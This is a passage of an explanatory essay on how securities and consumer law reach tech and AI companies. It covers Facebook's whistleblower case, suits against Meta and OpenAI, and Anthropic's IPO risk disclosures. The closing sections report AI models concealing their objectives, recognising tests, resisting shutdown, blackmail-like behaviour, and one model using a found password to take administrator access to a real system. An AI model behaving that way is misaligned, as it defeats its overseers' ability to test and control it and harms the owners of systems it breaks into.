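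Both figures could be true, because the first is a share of the posts Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hateful posts. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40 of them, 39 of which its software found first. The company can accurately report that its software found about 97% of the removed posts first, but 960 hateful posts remain up. An investor who took the 97% as a measure of how well the system worked would have been badly mistaken, so the figure looks like a good example of a half-truth.

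Facebook's lawyers pointed out that the sentence containing the 3-5% estimate also called the company "the best in the world at it". Facebook preferred to measure prevalence, or how often users saw hate speech, and said this was falling. Prevalence is arguably the better measure of harm, since a post that nobody sees does little damage. But if Facebook believed that, neither the 3-5% estimate nor the 97% figure was very informative.

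Facebook told investors that duplicate accounts, meaning extra ones opened by people who already had an account, might make up about 11% of its reported monthly users worldwide. In spring 2021 its staff examined roughly 5,000 recent sign-ups and found that existing users had opened at least 32% and perhaps as many as 56% of them. A May 2021 memo noted that Facebook often had more American users in their twenties than there were Americans that age.

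The 11% covered all accounts, whereas the internal study covered only new ones. A small example shows how both could be right, and why the difference matters:

| | Before | New accounts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Duplicates among them | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Actual people | 84 | 5 | 89 |

Half of the new accounts are duplicates, but duplicates are still only 11% of the total. Accounts have grown by 11%, while the number of people has grown by only 6%. Advertisers want to reach people, so an investor trying to predict Facebook's sales would care about the 6% figure.

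Facebook argued that nobody had shown the results applied to all new accounts, let alone to its whole user base. It had also warned investors that duplicates were hard to measure and that the real number might "vary significantly" from its estimate. The judge agreed with Facebook and called the 5,000 sign-ups a small sample. Her point about sample size is doubtful, because 5,000 accounts would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about one and a half points if staff chose them at random. The wide range from 32% to 56% more likely reflects how hard it is to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. Facebook's better argument was that the study did not contradict anything the company had said about accounts as a whole.

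### Why she complained of fraud on investors

Most of Haugen's evidence was about harm to users, but the United States had no agency responsible for the safety of social media. A 1996 law also protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. But the SEC can act against any listed company that misleads its investors, whatever the subject.

*Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*, an article from the Syracuse Law Review, explains that Haugen sought the programme's legal protections as well as enforcement by the SEC, and believed that "the path forward is about transparency and governance". A complaint about misleading statements suited that aim better than a demand for damages, because a company remedies a misleading statement by telling the truth.

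She still had to explain why investors would care. Facebook made the vast majority of its $86 billion in 2020 revenue from advertising, according to BLB&G's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the law firm for the investors who later sued. If parents kept their children off Instagram, advertisers left or governments imposed new rules, that revenue would fall. One of the 2022 complaints, quoted by Gizmodo, argued instead that "[s]ome investors simply will not want to invest" in a company that handles misinformation badly and then misleads people about it.

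The argument from revenue is stronger because investor law is about the value of the shares. So the complaint about duplicate accounts fits investor law best, though it describes the least danger to the public. Human trafficking is terrible for its victims, but stopping it on Facebook might barely change the company's profits.

### What the SEC did, and what the press did

The SEC is not known to have brought any enforcement action based on Haugen's complaints. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its first-quarter 2026 report, says that since September 2021 governments have investigated a former employee's allegations and sent the company requests about them. It does not name the SEC or give any outcome.

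The SEC usually investigates in private and often closes a case without an announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it studied Haugen's documents and found too little to prove fraud, or never looked at them seriously. It had the power to act against Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over its risk-factor warnings in the Cambridge Analytica affair. If a whistleblower's tip had led to that case, the award would have been between $10 million and $30 million. Haugen can receive an award for her 2021 complaints only if the SEC wins a case based on them.

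The public learned about Haugen's evidence in 2021 from journalists. The *Journal* chose the documents, explained them and asked Facebook to respond, and CBS published the complaints themselves. If Haugen had gone only to the SEC, her evidence might still be confidential. The SEC's whistleblower programme still helped her by giving her a lawful place to take company documents and some protection against retaliation. It also encouraged her lawyers to match each internal finding with a public statement, which made the material easier for reporters and other lawyers to use. But the riskiest thing she did was give material to the newspaper, which neither Rule 21F-17 nor the Dodd-Frank protections covered.

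### The Ohio pension fund's suit

Investors began suing within weeks of the first articles. In July 2022, the Ohio Attorney General announced that the court had chosen Ohio's public employees' pension fund and PFA Pension, a Danish fund, as lead plaintiffs because they had the largest financial interest. The funds are suing under Rule 10b-5 on behalf of people who bought Facebook shares between April 27 and October 21, 2021.

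The funds challenged 60 statements by the company and its executives. On September 30, 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín let them continue with 14.

| Subject | Statements challenged | Statements allowed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient treatment of famous users | 16 | 2 | An independent report supported the investors on these two |
| Algorithms, hate speech and misinformation | 23 | 0 | Too little detail about the internal documents, which also did not clearly contradict the statements |
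| Instagram and young users | 17 | 12 | The internal research contradicted much of what Facebook had said |
| Duplicate accounts and user growth | 4 | 0 | A study of new accounts did not disprove the published figures |

The ruling showed that a lawsuit based on leaked documents may fail for lack of details that a newspaper can leave out without making its article less accurate. The funds had relied heavily on sentences that the *Journal* had quoted from internal documents. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, the judge wanted to know who had written each document, who had received it and what it was based on, and the funds often could not tell her. They had an internal analysis in which Facebook's own systems caught only 2% of hate speech, against 98% reported by users. This seemed to contradict the 97% claim directly, but the analysis had no date, and nobody could say what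 data it covered.

The funds alleged that a Facebook system called cross-check shielded at least 5.8 million prominent users from Facebook's normal rules. The company had said that the system applied only in limited circumstances. In October 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, reported that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. Because this report supported the leaked documents, the judge allowed the claims about two of the statements.

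The judge also had to decide whether executives knew their statements were misleading. The funds had alleged that the research on teenagers was open to every employee, and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. She found this insufficient because the funds had not shown what he or other executives had read. But she inferred that Zuckerberg and two other executives had seen the company's research, because they had discussed it publicly, in two cases in testimony to Congress. She dismissed the claim against Mosseri, who had spoken about outside research.

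The inference is sensible, since someone who describes a study to Congress has presumably looked at it. It also makes executives harder to sue if they say nothing specific about their company's research, much as *Macquarie* protects companies that say nothing at all. The judge also dismissed claims over vague assurances, such as the statement that Facebook was taking "significant steps" against misinformation.

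The funds still have to show that the disclosures, and not something else, lowered the share price. They attribute a fall of nearly $13 a share to revelations about Instagram on September 14 and 28, 2021. The shares fell a further $16.78, or about 5%, on the first trading day after Haugen's television interview, but a technical failure also took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours that day. The judge found the funds' explanation plausible enough for the case to continue, but Meta will probably use event studies to dispute it, as Exxon did.

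Once the case entered discovery, the funds no longer had to rely on newspaper quotations. In February 2026 they filed a new complaint that revived the claims about algorithms and added others about encryption and age checks. Meta asked the judge to dismiss it, citing six internal documents. MLex's *Investors defend US complaint against Meta over 'Facebook Files'* (2026) reports that in May the funds accused Meta of cherry-picking those six documents and ignoring 270 others, along with sworn testimony from 18 depositions. This is the latest reported step in the case.

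A different shareholder had less success with a separate suit over what Meta had told shareholders about protecting children. Meta won that case in October 2024 (Stempel, 2024, *Meta Platforms defeats shareholder lawsuit over child safety claims*).

### The states' and families' cases

Cases brought on behalf of users and their families moved faster, and several reached juries or settled in 2026.

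| Case | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's suit over child safety | March 24, 2026 | Jury ordered Meta to pay a $375 million civil penalty |
| First Los Angeles trial over injury to a young user | March 25, 2026 | Jury awarded $6 million, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube; Meta said it would appeal |
| States' federal suit over young users | August 26, 2026 | Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion and change its products |
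| New Mexico's suit over data privacy | Autumn 2026 | Jury found that Meta had misrepresented its practices; the penalty was still in dispute in October |
| Second Los Angeles injury trial | October 30, 2026 | Meta settled during jury selection |

The two New Mexico cases are separate, and the privacy case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal rather than Haugen's disclosures. Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues* reports that the state asked for a penalty of $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta argued for between $345 million and $3.45 billion. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta's settlement in the second Los Angeles case left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only remaining defendant.

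The states' federal suit has the clearest connection to Haugen. The attorneys general who led the investigation began it after the *Journal*'s 2021 articles, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). They sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing its products to be addictive, misleading the public about the danger, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. They sued under consumer law and a federal children's privacy law, not investor law.

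The evidence began with Haugen's documents, but the states also had their own powers to investigate, and other former employees came forward. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety when it designed its products. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) announced that the judge had refused in June 2026 to end the case before trial.

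The settlement came eight days after the trial opened. It limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default, blocks them from using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and bans showing teenagers how many likes a post gets. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, and a court order will forbid the company from making misleading statements about its safety features. These terms come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

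Meta (2026) presented the deal as building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta can afford the $17 billion, which would be $1.7 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The limits on teenagers' use may cost it more, because its advertising revenue depends on how long people spend on its apps.

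The settlement had a drawback for anyone who wanted to learn what Meta knew, because Mosseri had only begun to testify and Zuckerberg, whom the states were expected to question in front of the jury, no longer had to appear in that trial. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge quickly approved the deal but raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was using attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The new auditor will have broad access to information inside Meta and can take concerns to the attorneys general, but California's summary of the terms mentions no duty for the auditor to publish its findings.

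## What the law reaches while an AI developer is private

Facebook had been a public company for nine years when Frances Haugen complained about it to the SEC, so her lawyers could compare the documents she had copied with years of public filings. OpenAI has never published a prospectus or an annual report. It is private, meaning it sells shares only to investors it chooses, and those shares don't trade on a stock exchange.

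Securities-fraud law applies to private companies as well as public ones. Rule 10b-5 covers the purchase or sale of "any security", which includes a share in a start-up. New York's Martin Act covers private sales made in or from the state. In 2023 New York's attorney general used it to sue Digital Currency Group, a private cryptocurrency company, for allegedly helping to hide more than $1 billion of losses. An AI developer that lies to private investors about its models can therefore break the same laws that New York accused Exxon of breaking. But far fewer people hear what a private company tells its investors than hear what a public company tells its own, and few of them have a reason to challenge it.

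### Two private companies accused of lying about their technology

Theranos, a private company in California, raised more than $700 million while claiming that its small machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, the machine could perform only a few of the tests, and Theranos ran most of the others on equipment made by other companies. Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, also told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but actual revenue was little more than $100,000.

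In January 2022 a federal jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, and the judge later sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. The same jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, some of whom had received wrong results. Another jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, on both sets of charges. In Holmes's case, investor law punished lies about a dangerous product when the patient charges failed. Employees, rather than investor law, exposed the danger by going to laboratory regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its articles in October 2015, more than two years before the SEC sued.

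In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the private start-up Nate, which had raised more than $40 million. Nate offered a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand.

Both cases were about whether a product worked, which affects how much a company can sell. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer whose model worked well but who had hidden evidence that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would have to find a misleading statement the developer had made to investors about that danger, and show that the danger mattered to the value of the shares.

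Legal scholars have argued that frauds at private companies get too little attention. In *Private Company Lies* (2020), the law professor Elizabeth Pollman points out that courts and academics have developed the law on Rule 10b-5 almost entirely around listed companies. Many private investors can afford their losses, she writes, but the lies also hurt other shareholders and people who deal with the company, so she wants more public enforcement. Verity Winship's *Private Company Fraud* (2020) also considers the SEC's role in policing these companies. The SEC now has fewer enforcement staff. It asked for 1,178 for its 2026 fiscal year, compared with 1,424 two years earlier, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

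### What private companies can keep secret

A private company has no duty to publish annual or quarterly reports. This limits what the public knows, and it can also make fraud harder to prove, because a journalist or employee who finds an alarming internal document may have no statement to investors to compare it with.

Most large private companies raise money through private placements under Regulation D, a set of SEC exemptions from the rules for public offerings. One of these, Rule 506(b), lets a company raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, who include large institutions and people with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. The company does not have to give these investors any particular information. It files a short notice called Form D with the SEC, which covers details such as its directors' names and the size of the offering, but not the risks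 of its products.

Large investors can ask a developer for more information before they invest, and Rule 10b-5 applies to the answers. But the investors normally promise to keep those answers confidential, so even a frank warning about a dangerous model would not reach the public.

A private company may have to start publishing reports if it gets too many shareholders. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares with the SEC once 2,000 people hold it, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to list. The count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay, and it usually treats a fund as one holder, however many people have money in it. Suppose an AI developer has the following backers:

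| Backers | People or firms with a stake | Holders who count towards the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current and former employees paid in shares | 4,000 | 0 |
| Companies and venture capital funds | 300 | 300 |
| 50 pooled investment funds with 100 members each | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total | 9,300 | 350 |

This developer could add thousands more employees and still be far below the threshold of 2,000. The exemptions have some limits. Someone who buys shares from an employee does count, and a company cannot set up a fund mainly to evade the threshold. But a company that controls who may buy its shares can usually stay private for as long as investors will fund it.

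Some information about a private developer comes out through shareholders that are publicly traded. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, for example, Microsoft disclosed that its stake of about 27% was worth $135 billion. Such disclosures are mainly financial, because Microsoft has to tell its own investors what the stake is worth but does not have to tell them what OpenAI's safety tests found.

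### Why private investors seldom sue

Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act lets buyers in a public offering recover their money if the prospectus was misleading, without proving that the seller intended to deceive them. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that buyers in a private sale can't do the same, because a prospectus is a document that describes a public offering. The buyers of Alloyd, a packaging company, had tried to cancel the purchase after learning that its earnings were lower than the sellers had estimated. They argued that the contract of sale was a prospectus.

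As a result, investors in a private placement who sue under federal law usually have to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. They also face the same halt on discovery that Exxon's shareholders faced. State law can help them. In California, where OpenAI is based, a buyer doesn't have to prove intent or reliance to recover from a seller who made a misleading statement, but the seller can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

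Investors in a private company also have difficulty suing as a class. Exxon's shareholders could be presumed to have relied on the company's public statements because they had all bought at a market price that reflected those statements. Without such a market, each investor generally has to prove what the company told them and that they acted on it. The Supreme Court has allowed a different presumption of reliance in cases that are mainly about omissions, but in *Macquarie* it later ruled out claims under Rule 10b-5(b) for pure omissions. A private company also has no daily share price to fall when bad news comes out, so its investors may not know for years whether they have lost anything.

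Investors who could afford to sue alone may not want to. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) $110 billion of new investment from three companies: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power. If either accused OpenAI of fraud, it would reduce the value of its own stake in OpenAI and might lose a very large customer. A hedge fund that had put nearly $100 million into Theranos did sue, but not until a year after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the company.

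### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not made a final decision on when to go public. SEC staff can comment on the draft and ask for changes, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish it until fifteen days before presenting the offering to investors.

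Even before this, in May, the prospect of a listing led ten state attorneys general to ask the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had personal investments in companies that did business with the company. They wrote that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because the funds hold pooled investments that would include those shares.

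In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of moving irresponsibly fast. "Given everything happening with safety," Altman said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). There is a reasonable case for waiting, since a newly listed company might find it harder to slow down. But the delay means that the public will not see OpenAI's prospectus while many people are worried about the dangers it would have to address.

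OpenAI was still private in early December. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported that its president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that he expected it to be ready to list in 2027. OpenAI does not seem to need a listing to raise money. Two days after Brockman's statement, Deutscher (2026) covered its latest private funding in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

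### What OpenAI told private investors

Private companies may still warn investors about risks to protect themselves in court. OpenAI gave prospective investors a long list of risk factors during its fundraising in early 2026. The public knows about it because CNBC saw a copy and described it in March:

- OpenAI depended on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".
- A conflict involving Taiwan could disrupt its supply of chips.
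- It had made commitments to spend about $665 billion on computing power by 2030.
- ChatGPT users or their families had filed at least 14 lawsuits in California, blaming its products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury".
- It faced three lawsuits from Elon Musk, one of its founders, or his company xAI.

CNBC's article does not mention any warning that OpenAI's models could escape human control or help someone carry out a mass attack. OpenAI may still have included those risks, since a short news article can leave out much of a long document. An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning about Microsoft a standard legal risk factor, unrelated to any future prospectus, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO, CNBC reports*.

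The document could matter in a fraud case because OpenAI told investors in it that the company was reviewing the users' lawsuits "in light of our existing industry-leading safeguards". If its staff had known, for instance, that those safeguards often failed in long conversations, an investor could call the statement a half-truth. OpenAI would probably reply that "industry-leading" is too vague to be material, and the rulings on Goldman's and Facebook's general assurances would support that argument. The statement also compares OpenAI's safeguards only with its competitors', so it could be accurate even if the whole industry's safeguards were poor.

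### The SEC's inquiry and the employee agreements

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. In December the SEC sent OpenAI a subpoena to find out whether he or others had misled its investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised in BusinessLIVE's *US SEC probes whether OpenAI investors were misled* (2024). The agency sought internal records from current and former officials and directors, and asked some senior executives to preserve documents.

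This shows that the SEC can demand a private developer's internal records soon after a sign of trouble, without waiting for investors to lose money. But some of the *Journal*'s sources saw the inquiry as a predictable response to the board's accusation, and one said the SEC had not identified any particular statement as misleading. The public learned about the inquiry through a leak and does not know its outcome or what the records contained.

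In a letter dated July 1, 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees told the SEC's chairman about the company's "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements, which they had described in a formal complaint to the agency. OpenAI's ban on disparaging the company had no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. The ban would violate SEC Rule 21F-17 if it impeded such reports. OpenAI had already said in May, after public criticism, that it would release most former employees from their promises not to disparage it.

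Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC has announced no similar action against OpenAI.

The whistleblowers' letter also reached Congress, and in August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed the agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced. Grassley (2024) also cited a *Washington Post* article in which employees said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date. The complaint about contracts fell under a clear SEC rule, but rushed testing would concern the agency only if OpenAI had misled investors about it.

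### Consumer suits against OpenAI

State consumer law applies equally to listed and private companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act on June 1, 2026, and added claims such as negligence and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, an order to change OpenAI's practices, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

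Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers when it was neither. One campaign showed a family using it to run a 2,000-acre farm. The state says these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It contrasts them with the death of Sam Nelson, a young man in Texas whose parents say ChatGPT told him it was safe to take kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax. The complaint also says that the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT about his weapon minutes beforehand. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two Florida shootings to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police.

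Much of the state's evidence was already public. The state quotes academic studies, a *New Yorker* profile of Altman, other people's lawsuits and Brockman's private diary, which he had to read from in May at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. Litigation can therefore make a private company's internal papers public, but that suit was a dispute between founders. Florida can probably add little to what the public knows unless it gets OpenAI's files through discovery and uses them openly in court.

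Other states have started by demanding documents. On June 12 OpenAI received a subpoena from a group of attorneys general, 42 of them according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. According to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, they asked for documents about the company's policies, its handling of consumer data, its activities involving minors, and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The states' case against Meta also began with an investigation of this kind.

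Consumer law is less useful if a developer uses its most capable model only internally, because there are no customers to mislead about it. The model could still be stolen or cause damage by acting outside the developer's control.

Delaware had another way to examine OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year before deciding in October 2025 not to object. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she said she had secured changes to the company's structure and action on safety. Her power to review the restructuring comes from charity law, so it would not apply to a developer that no nonprofit controls.

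### Protection for AI whistleblowers

An employee of a private developer who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC has the same Dodd-Frank protection as Haugen. But an engineer who finds that a model can help design a biological weapon may have no such violation to report, particularly if the company has told investors nothing about that risk.

In May 2025 Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees who report that an AI developer has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the government or inside the company, and no confidentiality agreement or arbitration clause could take away that right. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would protect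 employees even if no one had misled an investor.

California has already passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson or an ordinary programmer who saw the same evidence might not qualify. The danger they report must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

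The same law forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban resembles Rule 10b-5, except that it covers false statements to the public even if nobody has bought a share. The largest developers must also publish how they assess these risks, even if they are private. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth more than $1 trillion. But the law still gives employees and journalists a public statement, which private companies usually don't provide, to compare with the developer's internal documents.

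### AI risk inside large listed companies

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its own AI models. Both parent companies have been listed for over a decade and must report their material risks. Their size makes it easier for them to argue that a danger from AI is not material. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court said to judge an uncertain event's magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Suppose two companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI accident that brings $500 billion of claims:

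| | Small AI developer | Large technology company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $50 billion | $4 trillion |
| Most its shareholders could lose from the claims | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss | $50 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss as a share of the company's value | 0.1% | 0.0125% |

The large company's shareholders have an expected loss ten times as large in dollars, because their company could pay all the claims, while the small developer would go bankrupt. But their loss is only one-eighth as large as a share of the company's value, so the large company can more easily call the danger immaterial, even though the public faces the same accident.

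Whether a problem matters to investors depends on more than its size. In 1999 the SEC's staff accepted 5% of a figure such as profit as a first rule of thumb for accounting errors, but told companies not to rely on percentages alone. A minor AI failure can matter to investors because of what it implies about the main business. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion, as investors worried that Google was falling behind in AI.

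AI is also becoming a larger part of these companies. Meta told investors in January 2026 that it expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, largely because of AI. A company that spends this much on AI will find it harder to argue that investors don't care whether its models are safe to sell. It can more easily argue that investors don't care about dangers that would not slow sales.

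Companies that have long been publicly traded have discussed AI in their risk factors for years, but in general terms. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules document was real and said it had removed those passages. Meta had been filing public reports for thirteen years by then, but people learned about the rules from a leak to a journalist.

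## What Anthropic's and SpaceX's public listings revealed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, a record at the time. Both companies had to publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has so far shown only a draft of its own prospectus, and only to the SEC.

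Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most of what it disclosed about its models' behaviour was already public, and the newest facts were financial. But the warnings now carry more legal weight, because investors can hold a company legally responsible for statements in its prospectus much more easily than for those in a safety report.

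### What a company must do to go public

SEC staff review a company's confidential draft and write to ask for missing facts or clearer wording, and the company answers by letter. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The SEC publishes the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after it lets the sale go ahead, so Anthropic's letters cannot appear before mid-December.

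Those letters should show whether SEC staff asked for more detail about the dangers. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September with roughly 80 pages of risk factors, according to its report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages in the version that Anthropic published on October 26, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Some of the increase may be due to layout.

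Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who buy the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a strong reason to question the company's managers before the prospectus comes out.

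Section 11 also makes it easier for plaintiffs to obtain a company's internal files. They don't have to describe anyone's state of mind in the complaint, so it has a better chance than a Rule 10b-5 complaint of reaching discovery.

Forecasts in an IPO prospectus are legally riskier for the company than forecasts made later. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects a listed company from private suits over a prediction that turns out wrong. The company can qualify by labelling the statement as a prediction and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, it is protected unless the investors prove that it knew the prediction was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour, so if Anthropic predicted strong sales in its prospectus and again in its first annual report, only the second prediction could qualify.

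Anthropic's annual report for 2026 is due early next year, and quarterly reports will follow. The company must also announce certain events, such as a change of auditor, within four business days. The list of events does not include an alarming result in a safety test, so Anthropic would have to judge whether some other rule required it to disclose one.

The SEC may loosen these duties through its proposal for semiannual reports and its review of Regulation S-K. Only Congress can repeal Section 11, but an arbitration policy the SEC adopted in September 2025 could make it much harder for small investors to use.

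### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares it with the same section in several other companies' filings. The next longest, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, is 50,400 words, and Meta's is 15,600.

Many of the warnings are ordinary ones about competition, staff and regulation. The passages on AI itself are more unusual:

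- **Extinction.** Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers and policymakers, had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could threaten humanity's existence.
- **Concealment.** Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
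- **Testing.** Models may know when Anthropic is evaluating them. In the September draft, the company called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".
- **AI that builds AI.** Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a warning that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".
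- **Weapons.** The company's most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
- **Insurance.** A catastrophe involving AI could be too expensive for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry.

The insurance warning is the most useful of these for an investor pricing the risk. It means Anthropic itself could have to pay for a disaster, which could wipe out its shareholders.

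### How much of it was new

Very few of the facts about Anthropic's models were new. The table compares the main disclosures with what the company had already published.

| What Anthropic disclosed | New to the public? | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|---|
| Details of its financing by Broadcom, Google and Amazon | Apparently yes | |
| Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests | Mostly no | An earlier announcement that its models had hacked three organisations |
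| Models have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | No | Its safety report on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Models may recognise a test | No | Its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
| Models may conceal their objectives | No, although the warning about measuring alignment goes further | Research it published in December 2024 |
| Models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons | Mostly no | A more tentative statement in May 2025, when it tightened its safeguards |
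| AI could threaten humanity; safety measures could fall behind; insurance may be inadequate | General warnings | Its executives' essays and interviews made similar points about the first two |

The unauthorised access is the most concrete safety incident in the table. Mills writes that one model found a password and used it to gain administrator access to a real system. It then collected more passwords and keys, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Investors who had followed the company's announcements would already have known the outline of this, but many probably hadn't followed them.

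Anthropic had published more about the resources it devotes to safety outside its draft prospectus than in it. In the draft, the company described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its financial returns as unclear, but The Straits Times found no figure for how much it spent on that work. Earlier in September, Anthropic had announced that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The SEC's rules do not specifically require a company to disclose its safety budget.

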